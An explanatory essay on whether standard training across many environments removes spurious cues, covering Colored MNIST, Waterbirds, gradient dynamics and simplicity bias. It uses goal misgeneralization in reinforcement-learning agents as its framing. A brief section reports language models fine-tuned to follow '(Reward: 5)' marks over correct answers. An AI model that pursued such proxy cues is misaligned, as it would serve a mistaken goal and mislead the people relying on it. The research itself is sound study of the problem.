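# Does standard training on many environments discard environment-specific cues?

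## What is the claim, and what would it take for it to be true?

Machine-learning models usually learn from examples that come from more than one environment. The examples may be photographs from several countries, X-rays from several hospitals, or game levels that a program generates in bulk. Some patterns in such data hold in every environment, while others hold in most and fail in the rest. Researchers disagree about what ordinary training does with the second kind. One view is that a model trained across enough differing environments ends up relying only on what stays constant across all of them, and that an agent trained this way ends up with goals that track only what stays constant.

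*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a simulated mouse that searches mazes for cheese. The mouse is trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and an algorithm strengthens those that earn reward. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so the rule "go to the top-left corner" earns the reward in most mazes, while "reach the cheese" earns it in all of them. Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 95 mazes out of 100. A mouse that runs to the corner without looking for cheese still collects at least 95 rewards, so only the other five mazes can push training towards the second rule.

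### The terms

An *environment* is one source of training data or one kind of task, with its own statistics, such as a level in a game. Much of the literature calls this a "domain". A *cue* is a feature whose relation to the correct answer, or to reward, changes between environments. The top-left corner of the maze is a cue, which many papers would call a spurious feature. An *invariant feature*, such as the cheese, has the same relation in every environment. A *reversed environment* for a cue is one where the cue points to the wrong answer more often than to the right one. For the corner cue, a maze with the cheese somewhere else is a reversed environment.

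Image classification supplies the other standard case. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, imagine a network that learns to tell cows from camels. In one environment 80% of the cows stand on green pasture; in another, with photographs from a different country, 90% do. The green background is a cue and the shape of the animal is invariant. Their formal version runs as follows. Write $X$ for the input, $Y$ for the correct answer, $e$ for the environment and $\Phi(X)$ for whatever the model extracts from the input. For the usual measures of error, $\Phi$ supports an invariant predictor when

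$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e)=h] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'})=h]$$

for every pair of environments $e$ and $e'$ and every value $h$ that occurs in both. In words, the same extracted value warrants the same prediction wherever the picture came from.

An invariant feature need not be reliable. Arjovsky and colleagues built a test called Colored MNIST from images of handwritten digits. They labelled each image by whether its digit is below five, flipped a quarter of the labels at random, and then tinted each image red or green. The colour agrees with the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but the correlation reverses in the test environment, where colour and label agree in only 10%. The shape of the digit agrees with the label 75% of the time in all three environments, so during training the invariant feature predicts the label less well than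 colour does. The mouse's problem is easier because the cheese always marks the reward.

Standard training goes by the name of *empirical risk minimization* (ERM). It looks for the predictor $f$ with the lowest average error over all $n$ training examples:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

Here $\ell$ measures the error on one example. Nothing in the sum identifies which environment an example came from. In *pooled training*, each batch mixes examples from all environments, so the mouse sees the 95 ordinary mazes and the five odd ones in random order. Arjovsky and colleagues object that this shuffling destroys information about how the data change between environments, and that this information distinguishes a cue from an invariant feature.

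In a *shifting curriculum*, the mix of environments changes over time, by design or in response to the learner. According to *SimWorld Studio* (2026), which describes a system that generates scenes for simulated agents, this differs from fixed-environment training in that the distribution of scenes drifts between rounds, while the agent's update rule stays the same. A curriculum for the mouse might keep the cheese out of the corner as long as the mouse keeps running there. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) treats the choice of levels as a game between a teacher that picks them and a student that plays them. If the teacher has no preference among levels, the game reduces to random sampling from a fixed distribution, which is domain randomization, the reinforcement-learning counterpart of pooled ERM.

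To find out what a model relies on, researchers often leave one environment out of training and test the model there. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found that carefully implemented ERM did about as well on these *held-out environments* as methods built to find invariant features, which gives the optimistic view some initial support.

### The invariance argument

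The forum post *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* defends the optimistic view for agents (a wrapper-mind is an agent whose whole cognition serves one fixed goal). Set out as premises, the argument runs:

1. Every local cue fails in some training environment. (Some maze has its cheese away from the corner.)
2. Failure produces corrective updates. (The mouse reaches an empty corner, and training adjusts its network.)
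3. The updates remove the cue instead of adding an exception. (The mouse stops heading for corners; it does not learn "corner, except in mazes like this one".)
4. What remains is the feature that is constant across environments. (Only the cheese still guides the mouse.)
5. For an agent, that feature becomes its goal. (The mouse pursues cheese, in mazes unlike any from training too.)

The first four premises concern features, errors and updates. A classifier has all of these, so experiments in supervised learning bear on them directly. The step from failure to correction carries over least well to agents. Unlike a classifier, which receives the right label for every training picture, an agent receives feedback only on what it tries. A mouse that always heads straight for the corner may never find the cheese that would have corrected it.

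The fifth premise has no counterpart in a classifier. If a network labels a cow on a beach "camel", we could say that it failed to recognise the cow or that it was sorting backgrounds all along, and its outputs fit both descriptions. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) notes that supervised learning offers no easy way to separate a failure of capability from a failure of goal. Reinforcement learning does, because capability corresponds roughly to a grasp of how the environment works, and the goal to a reward function. A mouse that runs through an unfamiliar maze without a wrong turn but stops in an empty corner has kept its skill and pursued the wrong goal. "Goal" here describes behaviour and need not refer to any part of the network. The forum essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the same caution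 about the word "motivation".

### Three meanings of "discard"

The claim that training discards a cue can mean that the cue no longer changes decisions, so the network still labels an image "cow" when the pasture is replaced with sand. A stricter meaning is that the cue has no weight in the output, the numerical score behind the decision. The claim can also mean that the network no longer represents the cue at all, so its internal activity is the same for pasture and sand.

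A cue can affect a network's score without changing its decision. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) studied networks that tell waterbirds from landbirds in Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures in which the background usually matches the bird. They found that a network's score for a picture is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clearly visible waterbird contributes +5, the background contributes +2 or −2, and the network answers "waterbird" when the total is positive. The network then classifies the clear picture correctly on either background. But if a distant, blurred waterbird contributes only +1, the network gets it wrong over land, where the total is −1.

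A network can likewise still represent a cue after it gives that cue less weight. The last layer of such a network computes a weighted sum of features from the earlier layers. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks by ERM on Waterbirds, where 240 of 4,795 training pictures break the link between bird and background. They then retrained only the last layer on a small set of pictures without that link, and the networks came to rely mainly on the bird. The earlier layers had not changed, so whatever they encoded about the background was still there. Without such retraining, the cue may not even lose its weight. *Complexity Matters* (2024) reports that spurious features persist in the representation and that their last-layer weights stay stable, especially when the cue tracks the label closely.

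To check whether a network represents a property, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that tries to read the property off the network's internal activity. A probe can succeed even if the network doesn't use the property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, found that language networks encode properties their task does not require, including some that occurred in the data only as random noise. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposes a more direct test of use, which is to remove the property from the representation and measure how performance on the main task changes. The absence of a feature from a network's output is also weak evidence that the network has discarded it. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, trained a small network to suppress its output for one feature. As long as the layer that encodes the input stayed fixed,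 resetting a single number in the output restored much of the network's ability to detect that feature.

For the invariance argument to hold, the cue must stop affecting decisions in both training and new situations. It can remain in the representation, since a mouse that pursues only cheese still has to perceive corners to get around them. Evidence that the cue has no weight would be stronger than any behavioural test, because such tests cover only the mazes someone thought to try.

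### What would test each premise

Whether every local cue fails somewhere (premise 1) is a fact about the training data, so one can check it before training a model. Checking every cue is difficult, though, and the number of environments is a poor guide. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a game that generates a fresh layout for each level, but the coin in their training levels was always at the right-hand end, beside a wall. "Move right" would therefore never fail in such levels, however many one generated. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of how developers build training environments for language-model agents, recommends broad coverage of tasks, states, tools and wording because agents in homogeneous environments may overfit to surface patterns. Such coverage helps only if it includes the variation that makes the cue fail.

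Arjovsky and colleagues quantify how diverse the training environments must be for linear models. Two random subsets of one large data set add no diversity, because they share the same statistics. If the input has $d$ dimensions and the representation has rank $r$ (roughly, the number of independent features it keeps), their theorem requires more than $d - r + d/r$ environments that differ in sufficiently independent ways. With $d = 100$ and $r = 10$, that means more than 100. They call this requirement pessimistic, and two environments were often enough in their experiments. But the theorem concerns predictors that satisfy an explicit invariance condition, which ERM does not impose.

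The evidence for premise 2 is in the training record: the errors on exceptional cases, the size of the updates those errors cause and, for an agent, whether it ever reaches the states in which a different choice would have earned more reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues model realistic training as stopping within some tolerance of the best achievable average return. A mouse that fails only in very rare mazes may already be within that tolerance, with little training pressure to improve further.

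Training accuracy cannot show whether a model has dropped a cue or kept it and added exceptions (premise 3). In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) compare such exceptions to Ptolemy's epicycles, the extra orbits that let astronomers account for the planets' backward motion while keeping Earth at the centre. In their simulation, a cue agrees with the label in 90% of training examples. A second feature always tracks the label, but is slower to learn because its scale is smaller. If the inputs contain nothing else, the model relies on the cue at first, then shifts to the second feature because the cue fails on the exceptions. If each input also contains its own random detail, the model keeps the cue and uses that detail to memorise the exceptions. Both models fit the training data perfectly, so telling them apart requires new examples in which the cue is wrong.

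Exceptions can also be partial, with a policy following the environment-specific cue only some of the time. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines a mouse that Langosco's team had trained with the cheese always in or near the top-right corner. The mouse ignores the cheese and goes to that corner in some new mazes, but goes to the cheese in others.

Premise 4 assumes that the model has learned the invariant feature and that only one such feature is available. Removing the cue tests the first assumption. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the Waterbirds backgrounds with plain grey. Networks that had trained with the background matching the bird in 95% of pictures then scored 93.7% on the kind of picture they handled worst, compared with 73.8% with the backgrounds in place. They had learned to recognise the birds, but the background was still causing errors.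 The second assumption can fail too. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, so both colour and shape marked the reward in every training maze. When they offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it usually went for the gem. Both features were invariant in training, and the premise doesn't determine which one the agent will follow.

The same ambiguity affects goals (premise 5). Two goals can produce identical behaviour throughout training and different behaviour outside it, which *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls goal-environment ambiguity. A commenter on *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* adds that an agent might learn the constant feature as a fact about its training and keep pursuing something else. Evidence on this premise has to come from new situations where the candidate goals would lead to different actions and the agent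 is still competent enough for its choices to indicate its goal.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran a test of this type. They trained agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, some with one target and some with two in succession. They then placed each agent in new mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs with 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first. Training had not required consistent choices, yet when they gave each object a single score per agent, the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs left out of the fitting. Agents of this kind have preferences consistent enough that we can ask which features of the training environments they track.

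## When does minimising average error reward keeping a cue that varies between environments?

ERM rewards any cue that lowers the average error over the training mixture, even if the cue doesn't hold in every environment. We can see how large that reward is by considering what the best possible predictor would do with unlimited data and computing power but no record of which environment each example came from.

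Take all the training images that show a digit shaped like a low number and tinted red. Some come from one environment and some from another, but the predictor receives the same input each time and has to give the same output. For the usual measures of error, the best output is the share of those images that carry each label, counted over the whole pool. The environments therefore affect the predictor only through their mixture. (This changes if the input itself gives the environment away, because the predictor can then treat the cue differently in each.)

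### How much weight a cue gets

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces Colored MNIST to two bits of input, the shape $X_s$ and the colour $X_c$. Shape, colour and the label $Y$ each take the value +1 or −1, and the two labels are equally likely. Shape agrees with the label at the same rate $p_s$ in every environment, while colour agrees at a rate $p_e$ that depends on the environment $e$. Within an environment, shape and colour are independent given the label, so images with a misleading shape are no more likely than the rest to have a misleading colour.

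Now pool the environments, with environment $e$ supplying a share $w_e$ of the examples. Because the rate for shape never changes, the two features remain independent given the label, and the only thing that matters about colour is its pooled agreement rate:

$$p_c = \sum_e w_e\, p_e$$

Bayes' rule then gives the log-odds of the label, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

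$$\ln\frac{P(Y=+1\mid X_s,X_c)}{P(Y=-1\mid X_s,X_c)} = X_s\ln\frac{p_s}{1-p_s} + X_c\ln\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}$$

Each feature's vote has weight $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which is zero at 50% and grows as the feature becomes more reliable. Below 50% the weight is negative, so the predictor treats the feature as evidence for the opposite answer. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit Nitzan and Paroush with showing in 1982 that these are the best weights for combining the votes of independent experts whose competence is known.

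### Shape against colour

In Colored MNIST, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time, which gives it a weight of ln 3, or 1.10. Colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. If the two environments are equally large, colour's pooled rate is 85% and its weight is 1.73.

When shape and colour point to the same label, their log-odds add up to 2.83, a probability of 94%. When they conflict, the log-odds favour colour's label by 0.64, a probability of 65%. The predictor therefore always gives the label that colour points to, so it is right 85% of the time in training, ten percentage points more than with shape alone.

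Kamath and colleagues derive the same predictor and apply it to the reversed test environment, where colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time. There, the predictor is wrong in 90% of cases and has a squared error of 0.985. On the same scale, a predictor that always outputs zero scores 0.5, and one that uses only shape scores 0.375, the same as in training.

If we add that reversed environment to the training data in equal proportion, the pooled rate for colour drops to 60% and its weight to 0.41. The predictor now follows shape whenever the two cues conflict, but it assigns a higher probability to its prediction when colour agrees with shape. Adding a fourth environment, with agreement at 20%, brings the pooled rate to 50% and the weight to exactly zero. The table gives these mixtures and two others, with all environments in a row the same size.

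| Colour's agreement rate in the training environments | Pooled rate | Colour's weight | Probability of shape's answer if colour agrees | Probability of shape's answer if colour disagrees | Accuracy where colour agrees 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 80% | 85% | 1.73 | 94% | 35% | 10% |
| 90%, 80%, 10% | 60% | 0.41 | 82% | 67% | 75% |
| 90%, 80%, 10%, 20% | 50% | 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
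| 49 at 90%, 49 at 80%, 2 at 10% | 83.5% | 1.62 | 94% | 37% | 10% |
| 90%, 10% | 50% | 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

### Losing the casting vote and losing the weight

In the three-environment mixture, colour no longer changes which label the predictor chooses, but it still affects the probability the predictor assigns to that label. Someone who measured only accuracy would conclude that the predictor ignores colour, because its accuracy is 75% in every environment.

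Kamath and colleagues work through a similar case. Shape agrees with the label 90% of the time, and colour agrees 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments. The pooled predictor always predicts the label that shape indicates, so reversing the colours changes none of its answers. But its squared error in the reversed environment is 0.28, compared with 0.18 for a predictor that uses only shape, because it is overconfident in some cases and underconfident in others.

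That remaining weight can still decide unclear cases, such as a smudged digit, as the background did for the blurred waterbird. A colour weight of 0.41 overrides the rest of the evidence whenever that evidence favours the other answer with a probability below 60%. It is therefore not enough for the invariance argument that a cue no longer decides the answer on the training examples.

The reduction in loss from keeping the cue shrinks faster than the cue's weight. Networks usually train on log loss, which is −ln of the probability given to the right label. A predictor that uses only shape has an average log loss of 0.562. Adding colour lowers this to 0.354 in the two-environment mixture, but only to 0.547 in the three-environment one. Between the first mixture and the second, the weight falls to about a quarter of its value and the reduction in loss to about a fourteenth. When the reduction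 is this small, other influences on training, such as a penalty on large weights, could plausibly determine how much the network still uses the cue.

### Why failure in some environments is not enough

Minimising average error removes a cue only when the cue is right as often as it is wrong over the whole mixture of environments. Otherwise the best predictor keeps the cue, with a weight set by its pooled agreement rate. That balance is a much stricter condition than the first premise of the invariance argument, which requires only that each cue fail somewhere. Colour already fails in 10% and 20% of the examples in the two original environments, and the best predictor still follows it in every case.

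Whether training keeps colour depends on how much of the data comes from reversed environments, and has little to do with the number of environments. In the table, training on 98 ordinary environments and two reversed ones gives colour a weight of 1.62, while training on one of each gives it a weight of zero. If the original pair is mixed with a share $q$ of data from the environment at 10%, the pooled rate is $0.85 - 0.75q$. Once $q$ passes 13%, the predictor no longer always follows colour, but colour's weight reaches zero only at 47%. Beyond that the weight is negative, and above 80% the predictor always gives the opposite of the answer colour suggests.

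If a cue is helpful in every training environment, no choice of shares can remove it, because an average of rates above 50% is itself above 50%. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example with continuous quantities. One input causes the target, which also has random noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and a second input is a noisy copy of the target. The best linear predictor gives the second input a coefficient of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$. This is 0.91 when $\sigma^2 = 10$ and 0.95 when $\sigma^2 = 20$, and the coefficient for any mixture of those two environments falls in between. They also prove that, under standard regularity conditions, minimising the error in the worst environment is equivalent to training with a particular set of shares, so it doesn't produce the invariant predictor here either.

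Diversity among environments is different from balance. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure diversity by how far the varying features shift between environments. They conclude that a few diverse environments can be more informative than many similar ones. In one class of problems, halving the shift quadruples the number of samples needed. But their results apply to methods that recover invariant features using knowledge of which environment each example came from. In pooled training, two environments as far apart as 99% and 61% still leave colour with a pooled rate of 80% and a weight of 1.39. Colour gets no weight when the environments are at 52% and 48%, although they are almost identical, because their pooled rate is 50%.

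*Causal balancing* applies the rule by choosing training examples so that the cue and the label are no longer associated. *Causal Balancing for Domain Generalization* (2022) proves, within its model of how the data arise, that the best classifier on such a balanced distribution also has the lowest possible worst-case error over all environments. In the two-bit model, for example, the predictor that uses only shape loses ten points of accuracy in training, but a change of colours cannot reduce its accuracy in any environment.

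### When agreement rates mislead

The formula assumes that shape and colour are independent given the label. Without that assumption, a cue can agree with the label well over half the time and still not improve predictions. Suppose someone colours each image to match the digit's shape 90% of the time, without looking at the label. Colour then agrees with the label in 70% of cases, but only because shape does. Once the predictor has the shape, colour adds no information, so its best weight is zero.

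Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) distinguish two general cases in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*. If the probability of the label given the whole input is the same in every environment, ERM converges on the right predictor as the data grow. If the cue is an effect of the label, or shares a hidden cause with it, ERM keeps using the cue even with infinite data. They tested this on four versions of Colored MNIST. ERM did about as well as IRM in the version that matches the first case. It did poorly in the other three however much data it had, because more data from the same mixture only makes the estimate of the pooled rate more precise.

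### Varying the strength of a cue in language models

A cue that is right with probability $p$ gives the same pooled data as a mixture of an environment where it is always right and one where it is always wrong, in proportions $p$ and $1-p$. Experiments that vary $p$ therefore test the averaging rule. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) did this by fine-tuning language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions with "(Reward: 5)" beside one option and "(Reward: 0)" beside the others. The training label was always the correct answer, and $p$ was the probability that "(Reward: 5)" appeared beside it. At test time they moved "(Reward: 5)" to a wrong option and counted how often the model chose that option.

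On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the model Qwen3-8B chose the wrongly marked option 5.3% of the time after training at $p = 0.5$ and 94.6% of the time after training at $p = 1$, averaged over three training runs. When no options were marked, its accuracy was 91% and 86% respectively, so an ordinary test would have shown little of this difference.

At $p = 0.5$, the ideal predictor would still give the mark some weight, because with four options a mark placed at random would land on the right one only 25% of the time. The 5.3% is indeed a little above the 3% we would expect if the model ignored the mark and spread its errors evenly over the wrong options. This is weak evidence, though, because models that Jia and Wu fine-tuned on another question set without marks also showed some tendency to follow them.

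For mathematics questions, the rate of following the mark rose steeply over the values tested in between, and the midpoints of the fitted curves lay between about 0.86 and 0.94, depending on the model. The voting formula predicts that a model switches to following the mark when the mark becomes more reliable than the model's own answer. At $p = 0.5$ the models answered 81–87% of unmarked questions correctly, so the switch came roughly where predicted or somewhat later.

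The match is limited because the formula treats the reliability of the other feature as fixed. At $p = 1$, training led the models to follow the mark over their own answers, but it also made them worse at answering without it, and their accuracy on unmarked mathematics questions dropped to 32–41%. Jia and Wu suggest that following the mark may be a simpler rule to learn than solving the problem, but they did not test this.

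Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, trained text classifiers on two environments in nine setups. In some setups, they inserted a word that matched the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. Pooled ERM was 2.2 to 11.7 points more accurate than IRM on new examples from the training environments, but 6.9 to 58.1 points less accurate when they inverted the cue. Anyone choosing between the two models by accuracy on the training mixture would have picked the one that relied on the cue.

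### When the invariant feature is never wrong

In all these examples, the invariant feature is sometimes wrong, so a cue that varies between environments can improve predictions. As shape's reliability rises from 75% to 99% to 99.9%, its weight rises from 1.10 to 4.60 to 6.91, and the weight grows without limit as reliability approaches 100%. At 100%, shape alone determines the label, so the ideal predictor ignores colour. This holds even if colour agrees with the label in 99% of the training examples and no environment with the reversed relationship comes close to offsetting that agreement.

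In the maze example, the corner cue is right in 95 mazes out of 100, but it adds nothing for a mouse that already goes to the cheese. A network, however, is not yet trained to go to the cheese when it starts. It learns through a finite series of small updates, and early on the cue can reduce the error faster than the invariant feature does.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove that standard training can make a small two-layer network rely on a cue that the best network would ignore. The correct answer depends only on whether two of the inputs differ, but a third input, the cue, agrees with it in nearly all examples. The network learns the cue first. By the time it would have learned the true rule had there been no cue, it is right on almost every example where the cue agrees with the answer and wrong on almost every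 example where it doesn't. The proof requires the share of examples where the cue disagrees to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. For a fixed share, they have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule but doesn't forget the cue.

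## Are cues dropped when the intended feature already predicts perfectly?

Trained networks often keep a cue that the ideal predictor would ignore, even when the intended feature predicts perfectly, as it does in the mouse's mazes. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that the intended feature also predicts perfectly in two standard image benchmarks. The bird's body determines the label in Waterbirds, and hair colour determines it in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which blond men are rare. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on both benchmarks by ERM in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*. Average accuracy was 97.1% on Waterbirds and 94.8% on CelebA, but accuracy on the worst group of pictures was 70.0% on Waterbirds and 45.0% on CelebA.

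### The first step of training

Logistic regression computes a score, a weighted sum of the features, and predicts +1 if the score is positive. Suppose the invariant feature has size 1 and its sign always matches the label $y$, while the cue has size 3 and its sign matches the label in 95% of examples.

Each example pulls on a weight in proportion to the feature's value, multiplied by the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong label. With all weights at zero, that probability is one half for every example. The initial pulls on the two weights are therefore

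$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1 = 0.5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.95\cdot 3 - 0.05\cdot 3) = 1.35.$$

The cue's weight grows 2.7 times as fast as the other feature's. Since the cue is also three times as large, its contribution to the score grows about eight times as fast. After one step, the model is wrong on every example that contradicts the cue.

As the model becomes confident on the majority of examples, they push the cue's weight up less. Only the 5% of examples that contradict the cue push its weight down, and the weight stops growing once the two pushes are equal. The table shows the calculation with a learning rate of 0.1.

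| Steps | Invariant feature's contribution to the score | Cue's contribution | Score for the right answer when the cue is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.41 | −0.36 |
| 50 | 0.7 | 2.4 | −1.7 |
| about 230 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 6.0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 million | 13.0 | 1.5 | 11.5 |

The model classifies the exceptions correctly after about 230 steps, but it never unlearns the cue. The cue's contribution settles near 1.5, which is half of ln(0.95/0.05), while the contribution of the invariant feature keeps growing, but more and more slowly. At 10,000 steps, the cue still determines the model's prediction on any example where the invariant feature appears at less than a quarter of its usual strength.

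### Slow correction

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, call this a *statistical skew*. They studied linear classifiers on deliberately easy tasks, in which the invariant feature is always right and the cue takes only two values. If the cue is right with probability $p$ and nothing in the geometry of the data favours it, the ratio of its contribution to the invariant feature's after training time $t$ is at most of order

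$$\frac{\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)}{\ln t}.$$

The ratio goes to zero, but slowly, because a logarithm grows slowly. In the table above, training a thousand times longer only roughly halves it.

To look for the same effect in neural networks, they made two copies of each image in a set, one with a cue that matched the label and one with a cue that contradicted it. They then duplicated the matching copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. This added no new images and changed only how often each kind appeared in training. Networks trained on the unbalanced set relied more on the cue, both for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of objects and animals.

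### Cheap exceptions

Nagarajan and colleagues also describe a *geometric skew*, which persists however long training runs. When a linear model can separate the two classes, gradient descent on log loss gradually approaches the *max-margin* solution, meaning the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 for its correct label. On real images, the weights needed to reach that score with the invariant features alone grow with the number of examples, perhaps because a larger set includes more hard cases. The weights can be smaller if the model uses the cue for the majority of examples and fits only the few exceptions by other means.

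Their theorem bounds the weight given to the cue. Let $r$ be the size of the weights needed to fit the exceptions with invariant features, divided by the size needed to fit everything that way. For a cue of size 1, its weight is at least $1-2\sqrt{r}$ and at most $1/r-1$. If $r$ is 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6, and reversing the cue turns a score of 1 into −0.2 or lower. If fitting the exceptions takes weights as large as fitting the whole set, $r$ is 1 and the cue gets no positive weight. When they added a coloured line to CIFAR-10 images, whose colour was correlated with the class only in training, a standard image network lost at least ten percentage points of accuracy in the shifted test.

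Puli and colleagues found a severe case in a linear model. The stable feature had size 1 and was always right, the cue had size 10 and was right 90% of the time, and the other 298 inputs were noise. After training on 1,000 examples, the model classified them all correctly, with a loss of around one billionth. On test data where the cue was right only 10% of the time, accuracy was below 40%, and it was still below chance after 50,000 passes through the training data. The model had used the noise to memorise the training examples where the cue was wrong, much as in the simulation by Bayat and colleagues. The logistic example has no noise inputs, so only the invariant feature could fit such exceptions.

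Puli and colleagues attribute the reliance on cues to training's tendency towards max-margin solutions. They prove that, in their setting, any linear model that gives every training example the same score for its correct label must rely on the stable feature alone. Loss functions that discourage very large scores made networks less reliant on cues in several image and language tasks.

### Excess capacity

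A larger model has more ways to memorise. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, varied model size while weighting rare groups more heavily, so that each group counted equally in the loss. After this weighting, the cue agrees with the label 50% of the time, so the rule for noisy features would give it no weight.

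Small models behaved roughly as that rule predicts. On CelebA, the narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of the worst group, while wide networks that fitted every training example misclassified more than 60%. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, and no model large enough to fit every training example got below 42.4%. Average error fell with size on both datasets. Large capacity therefore makes the extra weight, one of the usual repairs, fail, but it doesn't explain why plain ERM fails here, because worst-group error without the extra weight was high at every size.

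Once a model can fit every example, multiplying the loss on some of them has little effect on what it learns, but deleting examples has a larger effect. When Sagawa and colleagues discarded majority examples until the groups were equal, larger models did better on the worst group as well as on average. On CelebA they kept only 3.4% of the data, and worst-group error fell to 15.1%. Reweighting and deletion produce the same agreement rate, so what a large network learns depends on both that rate and the number of distinct exceptions relative to ordinary examples.

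Sagawa and colleagues attribute their results to a bias towards memorising as few examples as possible. In their theory and simulations, however, the intended feature is noisy, so a model that relies on it still has to memorise some examples. When the intended feature predicts perfectly, geometric skew is the better explanation. A model also doesn't need excess capacity to rely on a cue, since the linear model of Puli and colleagues had fewer parameters than training examples.

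### Simplicity bias

So far the cue's advantage has been its size, but it can also have a simpler form. *Simplicity bias* is the tendency of standard training to find simple rules before complicated ones, or instead of them. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to classify with it. A feature that is high for one class and low for the other needs one piece, while a feature whose classes alternate in seven bands needs six.

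In one experiment, each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 stacked with a photograph of a car or a truck, and either half alone was enough to determine the label. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit. Shuffling the photographs among the images had no effect on their outputs, although one of the networks reached 95.4% accuracy when it had to use photographs alone.

In another experiment, the simple feature could support at most 95% accuracy, while each of the more complicated seven-band features predicted the label perfectly. Networks trained on data containing both kinds of feature reached only 94–95% accuracy on new examples, and scrambling the simple feature reduced them to chance. When the simple feature was left out of the data, the same networks learned the bands and reached 100%. With both kinds present, training accuracy was 98.4–99.9%, so the networks had evidently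 memorised most of the cases that the simple feature got wrong. Searching over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings did not fix this, and in related experiments neither ensembles nor adversarial training removed the bias towards simple features.

*Complexity Matters* shows that this outcome depends on the supply of data. Its networks received fresh examples at every step, so they could not succeed by memorising old ones. They eventually learned the true rule completely, even when an easier cue agreed with it 99% of the time. The cue delayed learning slightly up to a certain agreement rate, after which the delay rose sharply. Even a cue almost as complicated as the true rule slowed learning.

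### The head start inside a network

In a linear model, the gradient on each weight depends on that weight's current size only through the model's errors. In a network with several layers, the gradient usually also depends on the weight's size directly. Deng and colleagues analysed a two-layer image network whose units cube their inputs. This network learns each feature at a rate proportional to the square of what it has already learned of that feature, so a small early lead becomes a large one.

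If the cue has strength $\beta_s$, the intended feature has strength $\beta_c$ and the cue agrees with the label in a share $\alpha$ of examples, the network learns the cue first when

$$\beta_s^3\,(2\alpha-1) > \beta_c^3.$$

The condition for the logistic example is the same but without the cubes. A cue that is right 60% of the time would have to be five times as strong as the intended feature to be learned first in the linear model, but only 1.7 times as strong in this network. In a simulation where the cue was stronger than the intended feature and right 98% of the time, ERM scored 0% on the examples that contradicted the cue. When Deng and colleagues made the intended feature stronger instead, the network learned that feature even though the cue was still right 98% of the time. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives the condition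 without the cubes for early training in its own network model.

These results concern which feature the network learns first, and LaBonte and Muthukumar show how that feature can then hold back the other. In their network, the cue's early growth does not harm the true rule, which just starts from further behind. Later, the cue makes the network confident on most examples. Those examples then have less effect on training, so the true rule loses most of the signal it needs to grow. In a simplified one-unit version, the true rule's growth rate depends on the share of examples that contradict the cue. By their formula, the rate is 0.40 when that share is 10% and 0.09 when it is 1%.

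### When the effect fades

More training helps if the errors on exceptions persist long enough for the network to learn the intended feature. They may not persist if the data set is fixed and the network can use spare inputs to memorise the exceptions. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses networks that begin to generalise long after they have fitted their training data. When the signal and the penalty on large weights are both small, irrelevant weights settle quickly and the core feature emerges in a much slower phase. The irrelevant weights need not correspond to cues that predict the label, so this result only indirectly supports training for longer.

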